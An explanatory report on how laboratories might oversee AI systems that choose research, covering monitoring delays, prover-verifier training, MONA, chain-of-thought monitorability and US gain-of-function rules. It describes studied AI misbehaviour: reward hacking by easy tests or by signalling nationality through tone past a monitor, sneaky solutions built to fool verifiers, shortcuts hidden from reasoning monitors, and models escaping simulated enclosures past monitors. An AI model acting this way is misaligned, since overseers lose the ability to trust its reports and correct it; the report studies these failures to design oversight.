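| Human approver | Commands outside a pre-approved list | Before the command runs |
| AI reviewer, then a human one | Changes to the shared code | Before the change goes in |
| Automated monitor | Whole sessions, including the agent's reasoning | After the session, with a delay of about 30 minutes at OpenAI |
| Human auditors | A small share of flagged sessions, at roughly 30 summaries a week at Anthropic | After the monitor and a second filter |
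| Incident team | Serious alerts and staff reports | After someone or something raises a concern |

The first checks cover commands and shared code, and experiments often escape the shared-code check. Carlucci and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that AI-assisted review mainly concerns infrastructure, because researchers less consistently merge their code into the main codebase. An exploratory experiment may therefore get less review than a change to the software it runs on. A tiered rule would have roughly the same effect on small experiments, but here the lighter review results from where people store their code, not necessarily from anyone judging the experiment's stakes.

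Later reviews can also come too late to inform the decision. By the time a monitor's warning arrives, a reviewer may have already accepted the agent's code, often after reading the agent's own account of it. Permission exceptions also tend to accumulate, and people drop monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything. A new model can suddenly make the monitor less reliable, because developers tuned the monitor to the old model. Over time, agents also write more of the tests that people use to judge later work.

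OpenAI has tightened its response times since that analysis. Under its August rules, it aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. At the 1,000 tokens a second that Lermen assumes for an AI researcher, an agent could write 3.6 million tokens in that hour. Once staff decide to intervene, the central system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* stops a job's output within 35 seconds, so most of the delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding to act. In September, when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable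 models for 11 days.

Even an instant alert would probably not catch a badly chosen research direction. OpenAI's monitors check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Transformer points out that a capable model could sabotage research more quietly by steering researchers towards false leads, and every command involved might be harmless.

Carlucci and colleagues also found that public documents describe the power to pause or restrict a model, the upkeep of access rules, the assessment of catastrophic risk and the reporting of incidents, but don't name who is responsible for any of them. The documents name an official who can allow temporary internal use of a model before an audit is complete, but nobody who can withdraw that permission. A tiered system would need someone with that power, because moving a project to a stricter tier means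 little if nobody has the authority to stop it. OpenAI partly fills the gap in its August rules, which state that it expects its safety, security and research teams to pause suspicious activity. Companies may have assigned the other duties internally, and Carlucci and colleagues stress that they analysed published descriptions, not what any company does.

### Steering companies away from the riskiest research

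The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, has proposed a policy that would sort research directions by risk. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments prepare for the possibility that AI systems will automate AI research. Governments would first define thresholds at which this automation is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

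That would govern the choice of research, which the developers' own rules mostly don't do. But it would apply to a company's whole research portfolio and wouldn't require a person or an AI system to justify any particular project. Sorting the research could also be difficult. For example, a method for catching errors in AI-run experiments would make automation safer but would also speed it up. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that slowing research in this way would do more good than harm, partly because a government might implement the policy badly, so they recommend preparing for it but not yet putting it into effect.

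OpenAI has stated a limit on one of its own research directions. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* (2026), the company says nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, "unless and until it can be done safely". This limit applies to a whole line of research but doesn't cover the many smaller choices that might lead to it.

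### What developers don't publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't appear to have published any rule for when an AI system must explain its choice of research direction. They may have internal rules, or may think they don't need one while people still choose the main directions. They also haven't published data on how often researchers follow an AI system's suggestion about what to try next. Fist and colleagues say that the law doesn't require companies to disclose most information about automated AI research. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would make developers describe how they review risk assessments when deciding to use a model internally, but this requirement, too, is about models rather than research choices.

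Outside assessors may learn more. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to admit staff from four organisations, one of which, METR, will concentrate on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Assessors can see some of the company's models, code, training data and monitoring systems. But Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), says that none of them can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Researchers probably use the internal messages to argue about what to try next, so an assessor who can't read them would find it hard to tell whether a person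 or an AI system had made the choice.

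## What a required explanation costs and what it tells the reviewer

Requiring explanations only for high-stakes choices makes sense if explanations are too burdensome to require for every choice and informative enough to be worth reading. Explanations take reviewers' time, and a system may also choose worse when it has to justify itself, as Mule and colleagues' forecasting model did. Most of the other evidence comes from mathematics, programming and human science, so applying it to AI-chosen research is again an argument by analogy.

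### Training a model to show checkable work

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI measured such a trade-off between accuracy and clarity on grade-school mathematics problems. They first trained a model by rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answers were correct. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimised ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

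To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other in a prover-verifier game. The prover writes solutions. The verifier, a smaller model that took about a thousandth of the computing to train, estimates whether each solution is correct. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples that provers wrote in earlier rounds.
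2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

The next verifier trains on the latest sneaky solutions, so the prover has to find a new trick. The training aims at two properties:

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
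- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those that a prover wrote to deceive it.

Real models only approximate these properties, but by the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the starting model's. The prover's accuracy improved only half as much as it did when Kirchner and colleagues rewarded correct answers alone, a shortfall they call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model rewarded only for correct answers, which implies that the model started at about 40%.

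A loss of 20 points would be large, but it may not carry over to research. The problems were easy and came from a single dataset, and the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. Kirchner and colleagues think this may have exaggerated the loss.

Research could also be harder for this method, which needs problems with known answers in a subject where people can put their reasons into words. Kirchner and colleagues give face recognition as a counterexample, because most people recognise a face easily but can hardly justify their judgment. Research taste seems to be partly a skill of that kind.

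Training a research system this way would make it less accurate on every choice, including cheap experiments it was never asked to explain, because the training would change how the system chooses. Tiers can therefore protect the accuracy of low-tier choices only if the laboratory gets its high-tier explanations in some other way.

### Leaving the explanation to a second model

Kim and Lee tried one such way, which Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. They trained one model, the solver, purely to get correct answers. A second model, the translator, then kept the solver's answer but rewrote each solution so that a small verifier could check it.

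On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, so requiring an explanation barely reduced accuracy. A prover that had to solve and explain at once was right only 22.3% of the time. That comparison probably overstates the translator's advantage, because Kim and Lee didn't let the ordinary prover work through a problem before writing its proof. They also used Llama 2, a small model from 2023, as the solver, and nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check.

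If the method worked for research, a laboratory could let its system choose freely and run the translator only on high-tier projects. Requiring explanations would then reduce accuracy little, and the laboratory would mainly need to ration reviewers' time.

But the translator starts after the solver has chosen an answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer, a much weaker requirement than describing how the solver got there. When the solver is wrong, the translator has to argue for the wrong answer. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that it then does the same job as a sneaky translator. Their training penalises the more convincing defences of wrong answers, but this is possible only because the correct answers are known.

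In mathematics this may not matter much, since readers can check the proof itself. But a research proposal can't prove that a project will succeed, so a translator could write a persuasive case for a bad project, and the reviewer might have no way to tell until the results came in.

It would help if capable models explained themselves well without special training. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested this on 12 open models and about 84,000 samples of their written reasoning. They gave a weaker model the first few per cent of a stronger model's reasoning, then progressively more, and recorded how often it reached the right answer:

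helpfulness of the reasoning = the weaker model's average accuracy over all these portions

A stronger model that gave the answer only in its last line would score badly, because the earlier portions wouldn't help anyone. Across the 12 models, accuracy had a weak negative correlation with helpfulness (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked eleventh for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most accurate, ranked first, so capable models don't inevitably become unreadable. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) likewise found only a weak link between a model's ability and how well its reasoning could be monitored, and its direction varied with the model and the subject.

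More helpful reasoning tended to be longer. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked only tenth for brevity, and the short, efficient reasoning of Google's Gemma models was moderately helpful. A reviewer who wants enough detail to find a mistake will probably have to read more reasoning.

### Rewarding steps that a person can see the point of

A laboratory could instead train a system to choose only what people understand. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind, developed at Google DeepMind to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by doing something its developers wouldn't want. Reward hacking is especially hard to detect when it takes several steps, because an early step can look harmless and still set up the cheat.

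In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows. If *r* is the reward at each step and the task ends at step *T*, then, ignoring any discount for delay,

credit for step *i* = *r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*_T

MONA removes the later rewards and adds an overseer's estimate, *a*, of how useful the step will be:

credit for step *i* = *r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ

The AI therefore gets no reward for a first move's eventual payoff unless the overseer can see why the move should help. The full name, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, refers to combining short-sighted training with the overseer's far-sighted judgment.

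Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks, each with a built-in opportunity to cheat:

| Task | Possible cheat | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then the program | Write correct but very easy tests | High score, poor programs | Lower score, better programs |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on it | Hide the nationality in the rewritten text | Hid it and used it | Decided without it |
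| Push one block into a hole in a simple grid world | Block the camera and push in two | Blocked the camera | Pushed in one |

The loan task is the most relevant to explanations. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten application. The model with ordinary training learned to signal nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's small income surplus as a sign of low debt and an English teacher's identical finances as a cause for concern. The monitor almost never flagged this. A reviewer reading either summary alone would have seen an ordinary assessment.

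In the programming task, the model trained with MONA scored lower than the ordinary model but did not produce worse work, since the ordinary model had earned its extra points by writing easy tests. MONA would reduce quality if the score were accurate and the overseer failed to recognise a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. None of the three tasks included a comparable case, so the experiments don't show how large this loss would be.

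The loss could be considerable in research. Outcome training might teach a system to choose better than experts, but MONA teaches it to choose what its overseers expect to work. The experts tested by Wen and colleagues predicted which AI method would win at close to chance, so their approval would have taught a model little about that question. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the overseer can't solve this problem by looking at results, because the hidden signals about nationality came back when approval was based on what a fixed copy of the decision-maker did next.

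Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited. They thought it might be suitable sooner in special cases where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable. Those cases resemble a high tier, but the restriction is part of the training, as it is in prover-verifier games, so a laboratory would need one system for exploration and another for dangerous work.

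### Scientists who have to persuade reviewers

Human scientists face a similar problem, since most of them have to justify a project before they get money for it. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied how reviewers respond to unusual ideas. They ran a medical research grant competition with 150 proposals and randomly assigned 15 to each of 142 expert reviewers, which produced 2,130 scores. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its subject terms had never appeared together in the medical literature.

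Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field. The result on closeness is fairly convincing because reviewers were assigned proposals at random and couldn't choose what they read. The result on novelty is less certain because the researchers couldn't assign novelty at random, so the unusual proposals may have been weaker in other ways. The scores also don't show which projects would have succeeded.

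If AI systems had to persuade similar reviewers, the good projects they lost would tend to be original ones. Review would then do more harm than the rejection rate suggests, because an original project that succeeds may be worth far more than a routine one. A system that learned from its rejections might also stop proposing unusual projects, which the rejection rate would not show.

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) looked at what scientists do when funders give them more freedom. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private US funder, backs scientists for several years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health are usually shorter and support a project the scientist has set out in advance. *Incentives and Creativity* compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators with 393 scientists who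 had won early-career prizes and had similar records.

The Howard Hughes programme increased a scientist's output of papers by an estimated 39%, and output of papers in the most-cited 1% by an estimated 96%. Its investigators also had more flops, meaning papers that attracted less attention than any of their earlier work. One would expect scientists who take bigger risks to have both more hits and more flops.

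However, the institute chose its investigators, and it may have spotted promise that their earlier records didn't show. It also gave them prestige and generous, stable funding, so the 96% can't be credited only to freedom from written proposals. The institute still reviewed their work when their terms ended. The study therefore supports judging whoever makes the research choices by their record over several years, as long as the failures do no lasting harm.

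### Whether written reasoning shows why a model chose

Requiring explanations from an AI system may prevent some good research, but that could be worthwhile if the explanations told a reviewer why the system wanted a project. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, so a reviewer could look there for the system's reasons. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes whether a person can read this reasoning from whether it reflects what the model actually did. In the earlier example, a system could clearly explain that short Korean pages are mostly menus, even if it had cut them because the test set contained few short Korean texts.

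Training can make a model's written reasoning diverge from its behavior. In a small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

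If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number of mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. So the penalty would have removed few of the shortcuts a monitor could see and roughly quadrupled those it couldn't. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

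The run wasn't part of any released model, and it concerned cheating on tasks, not choosing research. But a laboratory could easily create the same pressure. If reviewers refused projects whose explanations admitted a risk, and the laboratory trained its system on the refusals, the system could learn to leave the risk out. Mowshowitz quotes Google as saying that it doesn't train directly against its monitors or use their output as a training signal, so that the reasoning stays informative. A laboratory could apply the same policy to reviewers' decisions, though a successor system might still learn to omit risks indirectly, for example if the laboratory trained it on approved proposals.

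Written reasoning may become less informative even without such mistakes. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. So watching actions isn't an adequate substitute for visible reasoning, and the institute says no other method can yet fully replace it.

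*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., November 2026), an OpenAI study, found that a model's ability to reason without writing anything down increases closely in line with improvements in pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. Developers want better pretraining for other reasons, so they are unlikely to avoid this side effect.

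Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, but that it then does worse on hard tasks. For now, this gives reviewers some reason to trust the reasoning they read when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing its reasoning out. A long analysis of experimental results may be that hard, but choosing an experiment on a hunch may not be, so the written reasoning could be least informative about the skill that outcome training improves.

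Outside reviewers often can't read the full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives users of its reasoning models only summaries, while Anthropic can return the full text, a summary or neither. Summarizing adds another step at which the account can come to differ from what the model did. *Beyond Training* concludes that current evidence doesn't establish that even the full text is faithful.

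### Reviewers who start from the agent's own account

A reviewer could test the claims in an explanation instead of accepting them as true, but this works only if the reviewer's judgment stays independent of the explanation. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, reporting on the analysis by Carlucci and colleagues, describes how reviewers lose some of that independence. An agent that submits code also submits its own description of what it did and why. The reviewer reads this description first and tends to accept the stated intention, so the description shapes what the reviewer looks for. Carlucci and colleagues expect this to happen even to careful reviewers, but they don't measure how often it causes a reviewer to miss a fault.

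Anthropic's command classifier did worse when it could also see the agent's messages and tool outputs. Kirchner and colleagues provide some further experimental support. They found that contractors became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as its training went on, although they warn that this test was a pilot with design flaws.

OpenAI's published examples show how the sneaky solutions changed. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution correctly gives Shawna's age as 9 but then gives 5 times 9 as 36. A later one multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. All the arithmetic in the later solution is right, so the reader has to go back to the question to find the error.

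A research proposal can go wrong in the same way, by misstating what an earlier experiment found and then reasoning correctly from there. To guard against this, reviewers could read the plain description of a project and write down their concerns before they see the system's case for it. They could also check the proposal's factual claims against the original records, since it is hard to spot a false premise by rereading a valid argument.

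### Predictions, limits and stopping rules

Some checks work regardless of how the system made its choice. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks ways of verifying an AI system's research. It puts formal proofs first, followed by tests that a computer can run and physical measurements, with human judgment much lower and a model's opinion last. ChemCrow's developers found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it graded the AI chemistry assistant's work, which included its own.

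Ding and colleagues also found that many research systems lack the materials required for a strong check. Of the 24 systems they examined, 83% had publicly released code, but only 38% had publicly released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Nine systems used their results to decide what to do next. Only one of those nine had a reliable external check in that loop, and it predated language models.

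A laboratory has no result to verify before a project starts, but it can ask for a prediction, a limit on the harm and a stopping rule. It can check each of these without trusting the system's reasons.

#### Predictions registered in advance

The system would submit a numerical prediction before the work begins, such as a 70% chance that a new training method will cut a model's error by at least 2%. It would also specify the test that decides whether the prediction came true, but it would have no access to that test. This would answer David Africa's complaint about post hoc choices in the shadow evaluation, because the system couldn't choose a measure of success after seeing the data.

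A laboratory can score such predictions with the Brier score, a standard measure from weather forecasting:

score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability that the system stated, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If the true chance is *q*, the expected score is

*q* × (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*) × *p*²

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The system therefore does best by stating the probability it actually believes.

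Small projects are a good source of practice. Suppose a system makes 24 predictions in a week and gives each an 80% chance of being right. If it is well calibrated, about 19 should come true. If only 14 do, the laboratory has good reason to distrust the system's confidence, because a well-calibrated system would do that badly only about 1% of the time. The laboratory can check this without understanding how the system chose the experiments.

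But the laboratory shouldn't reward the system for its score, because the system could improve its average by choosing experiments whose results are obvious beforehand. When the system states the true chance, its expected score is *q* × (1 − *q*), which is 0.25 for an even chance and about 0.01 for a 99% chance.

An accurate prediction can also hide cheating. If a system expects to raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the test, its prediction of a higher score will be accurate. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar problem for an overseer who consults a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden signal about nationality, correctly predict a high score, and so lead the overseer to approve the cheat.

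The outcome of a single large programme is known too late to inform the decision to start it. If a system gives a programme a 70% chance of success and it fails, that is weak evidence against the system, because three in ten such programmes would fail even if the system were well calibrated. Reviewers are left with the system's record on smaller projects, which may not predict its accuracy on large ones.

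#### Stopping rules

A stopping rule brings part of the test forward. Suppose that a programme costs 1,000 units, has a 30% chance of success, and reaches a checkpoint after spending 100. Without a rule, the laboratory can expect to spend 0.7 × 1,000 = 700 units on failure. If the checkpoint catches 60% of the programmes that would fail, the figure drops to

0.7 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 1,000) = 322 units

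The rule will sometimes stop a programme that would have succeeded. If it stops 10% of such programmes, the laboratory lowers its chance of success by 3 percentage points but saves another 27 units in spending. The rule then saves 405 units in total, and is worthwhile unless success is worth more than 405 ÷ 0.03 = 13,500 units. Again, the reviewer does not need to know why the system favoured the programme.

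The laboratory would have to set the stopping rule before the work starts and have software or a person enforce it. Otherwise the system could explain away a bad result, which is much easier than producing a good one. Stopping rules also don't prevent harm that occurs in a single step, such as releasing an organism or publishing a dangerous method.

#### Limits on harm

The caps described earlier limit an isolated training run in a way that a reviewer can easily confirm. For a modified virus, the system would have to show, for example, that the virus lacks a gene it needs to reproduce and couldn't easily regain it.

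That is an explanation an expert has to judge, but it concerns what the project could do, not why the system picked it. An expert can test the claim about the gene even if the system chose the virus on a hunch. The limit also protects people if the system chose the virus with bad intentions, provided the limit covers both the experiment and what others could do with the findings.

#### Whether these could replace reasons

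These checks might nearly be enough for a project whose only danger is its cost. The reviewer would see a prediction, the system's record on similar predictions, a budget and a stopping point. But the checks don't show whether a better approach was available. A system could accurately predict a 1% improvement from a year's computing while ignoring an approach that would have given 5%. The laboratory could also ask the system to register predictions for the main alternatives, and test a few of them in small trials before committing the full budget.

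For a dangerous project, the reviewer has to rely mainly on a limit on how much harm it could do. If experts can't establish one, an accurate prediction of success may even count against the project, because success could be what makes it dangerous. The reviewer then has to weigh the possible benefit against the harm, which requires an argument about what the knowledge is for and whether there is a safer way to get it. Even if the stated purpose is false, people can still judge whether the benefit is real and whether the project would deliver it.

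The explanation required for a high-tier choice could therefore leave out the system's account of its own motives. The system would have to give a prediction, a comparison with the alternatives, a stopping rule and evidence that any harm would be limited. If that limit was in doubt, it would also have to make a case for the benefits. Reviewers could treat any further reasons it offered as leads. This would be less than a full explanation, but reviewers could check nearly all of it without relying on the system's honesty.

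Requiring numerical predictions might reduce accuracy less than requiring a full explanation, as might a note that explains only a project's rating. Researchers could test this by adapting Mule and colleagues' set-up. One version of a model would give only its choice, another would add numerical predictions, and a third would write out its reasons. If the version with predictions chose as well as the one that gave only its choice, laboratories could require predictions for low-tier projects too.

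## Judging the stakes of a project before it is run

A tiered rule depends on someone estimating a project's stakes before anyone knows how it will turn out. The rater may have only a short description to go on, and has to judge from it how much harm the project could do and how likely that harm is. Nobody can measure either of these directly, so raters often look at something easier to observe. A laboratory could use any of five measures:

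| Measure | What it captures | How a rater checks it | A project it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources used | Computing, money, materials and time | Software reads the request and enforces a limit | A cheap experiment that makes a virus more contagious |
| List of hazardous topics | Whether the project involves a named pathogen, chemical or method | Someone looks it up | A dangerous change to an organism that isn't on the list |
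| Predicted consequences | What could happen, and how likely it is | Experts or a model judge each project | An unusual experiment with no past cases to learn from |
| Reversibility | Whether people could restore the earlier state | Someone tests the backup, which is easy only on a computer | A study that shows how to make a poison, since deleting the files doesn't make readers forget |
| Departure from analysed work | How far the project goes beyond conditions that somebody has already found safe | Someone compares it with a written description | A familiar technique used for a harmful purpose |

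Predicted consequences are the only measure that estimates the stakes directly. The other measures are proxies that take less work, and a laboratory with 1,000 proposals would probably need them for most of its sorting.

### Limits on computing

Computing is the easiest resource to limit, because software can count processor hours and stop a job that exceeds its allowance. Developers can also estimate the size of a large training run before it starts. For a language model that uses all its parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) on every token, a good approximation is

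operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold.

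An H100 processor running at 40% of its peak speed would need about seven million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations. The legal thresholds therefore apply only to very large training runs. To sort its ordinary experiments, a laboratory would need a much lower threshold, such as the 1,000 processor hours in the earlier example.

A fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to danger as training gets more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every *h* years, then

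computing needed after *t* years = computing needed now × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Suppose *h* is one year. An ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years, so a threshold of 10²⁵ would miss it. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but processors are getting cheaper, so more and more harmless projects would exceed it. Developers can also improve a model without a larger training run, for example by letting it compute for longer on each answer or by training it on a stronger model's output.

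Better research taste has a similar effect. The best models' compute multiplier in TasteVal has been doubling about every three months. If that continued for a year, a system could achieve with 1,000 processor hours what would take today's best system 16,000, at least on tasks like those in TasteVal. A laboratory that treated the amount of computing a project uses as a sign of danger would have to reconsider its threshold every few months, though the threshold would still limit spending.

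### From a list of pathogens to a test of outcomes

Cheap experiments can be dangerous in biology, so regulators there have judged stakes by measures other than cost. The US government changed its main measure in July 2026. Federal oversight had centred on a limited list of regulated pathogens, as Galen Cobb of FASEB, a federation of biology societies, explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bases oversight on what the research could lead to, whichever organism it uses.

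A list is useful because two people who consult it will usually agree. But it can miss work that makes an unlisted organism dangerous, and it can include harmless work on a listed one. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who supports the new policy, argues in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that no number of lists could cover everything biologists might do.

A list of suspicious phrases would be even less accurate. "Gain of function" is a common name for research that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and people often use it to mean dangerous work on viruses. Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, found nearly 20,100 biomedical papers with the phrase in the title or abstract. After several rounds of checks by software and people, only 145 appeared dangerous. A rater who flagged every paper with the phrase would have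 flagged about 138 harmless ones for each dangerous one. The rater would also have missed papers that Godbold and colleagues examined that described giving microbes harmful abilities without using the phrase.

#### What the government won't fund

The policy applies to research with a biological agent, such as a virus, a bacterium or a toxin. It is concerned with seven outcomes:

1. making the agent's effects more harmful;
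2. weakening immunity or a vaccine against it;
3. helping it resist treatment or escape detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it; and
7. creating or recreating an agent that is eradicated or extinct.

An outcome on this list counts only if the research could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in admissions that hospitals can't cope with, or serious losses in agricultural trade. Adapting a weakened vaccine virus to grow in a new type of cell might change which tissues it can infect, but would probably not meet this second condition.

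Funding then depends on how likely the outcome is and, for work abroad, on who does the research and where:

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research, which seeks or achieves a listed outcome or has a substantial risk of doing so | None |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which could potentially result in a listed outcome | Only after an independent federal body has reviewed it to make sure it isn't in the prohibited category |
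| Research in a country of concern, or abroad by people or institutions of concern | None |
| Other risky research in countries with inadequate oversight | Only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's ability to oversee the work |

This goes further than the tiered proposal, under which a good enough explanation could in principle justify any project. The government has decided that no explanation can justify a project in the worst category. That makes sense if reviewers can't reliably tell which of those projects will end badly, or if even a sound project would produce knowledge that is too dangerous to have.

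#### Who attests, and when work must stop

The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, is the first to judge whether the research falls into either gain-of-function category, and attests to the answer in writing before applying for federal money. If the research might fall into one, the investigator and a review committee of at least five qualified members at the institution prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the funding agency is interested, they also write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work out of the prohibited category. The independent body should normally make its recommendation within 90 days.

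The institution must attest that someone evaluated each proposal and that the investigator's answer was correct. The funding agency then looks for risky projects that the applicants failed to identify. The independent body may also audit up to 25% of the negative attestations, in which investigators said their work was outside both categories, but the policy sets no minimum.

The rating can change once the work begins. Investigators must keep checking their research, and institutions review approved projects at least once a year. If a project that hasn't had federal review turns out to be potentially dangerous, the investigator should stop, analyse the risks and inform the agency. If it may be in the prohibited category, the investigator must stop immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. Investigators who fail to recognise and report such a change can lose their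 current funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* adds that institutions may face claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

These penalties give scientists a strong reason to rate their own work cautiously. An AI system faces none of them, so self-attestation would be the least effective part for a laboratory to copy. The duty to stop is easier to transfer, because software can halt a job as soon as a result crosses a preset threshold.

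The policy also leaves out most of what an AI system could do alone. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even the design of a new biological agent, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The rules apply once someone proposes to make the agent. But the government counts dangerous information among the possible harms to society, and a finished design could qualify, so an AI laboratory would have to rate the design work separately.

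#### Where the line falls

ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, called the difference between the prohibited and reviewable categories "ambiguous as written" and warned that the definitions are broad while the penalties are high. Under the policy, research has "potential" if experts would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. The policy doesn't define a "substantial risk". Suppose experts give an experiment a 10% chance of making a dangerous virus more transmissible. That seems non-trivial, so the project needs at least a review. But two careful raters could easily disagree about whether 10% is also substantial, and if it is, the government can't fund the project at all.

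The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls, shares the concern. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes him as saying that agencies could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks the government means to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

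An earlier decision shows that raters can be too restrictive. In July 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) suspended funding for 40 experiments while carrying out the executive order that led to the policy. According to Reason (2025), even critics of gain-of-function research objected, because some experiments involved bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public.

Like the new approach, the government's 2024 policy was vaguely worded. Gillum and Vogel held a two-day workshop on the 2024 policy with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers, and described ambiguous language and a lack of actionable federal guidance.

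Other critics object to the ban more than to how the government draws the line. Allen Segal of ASM told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asks what gap in the existing safeguards another committee would fill.

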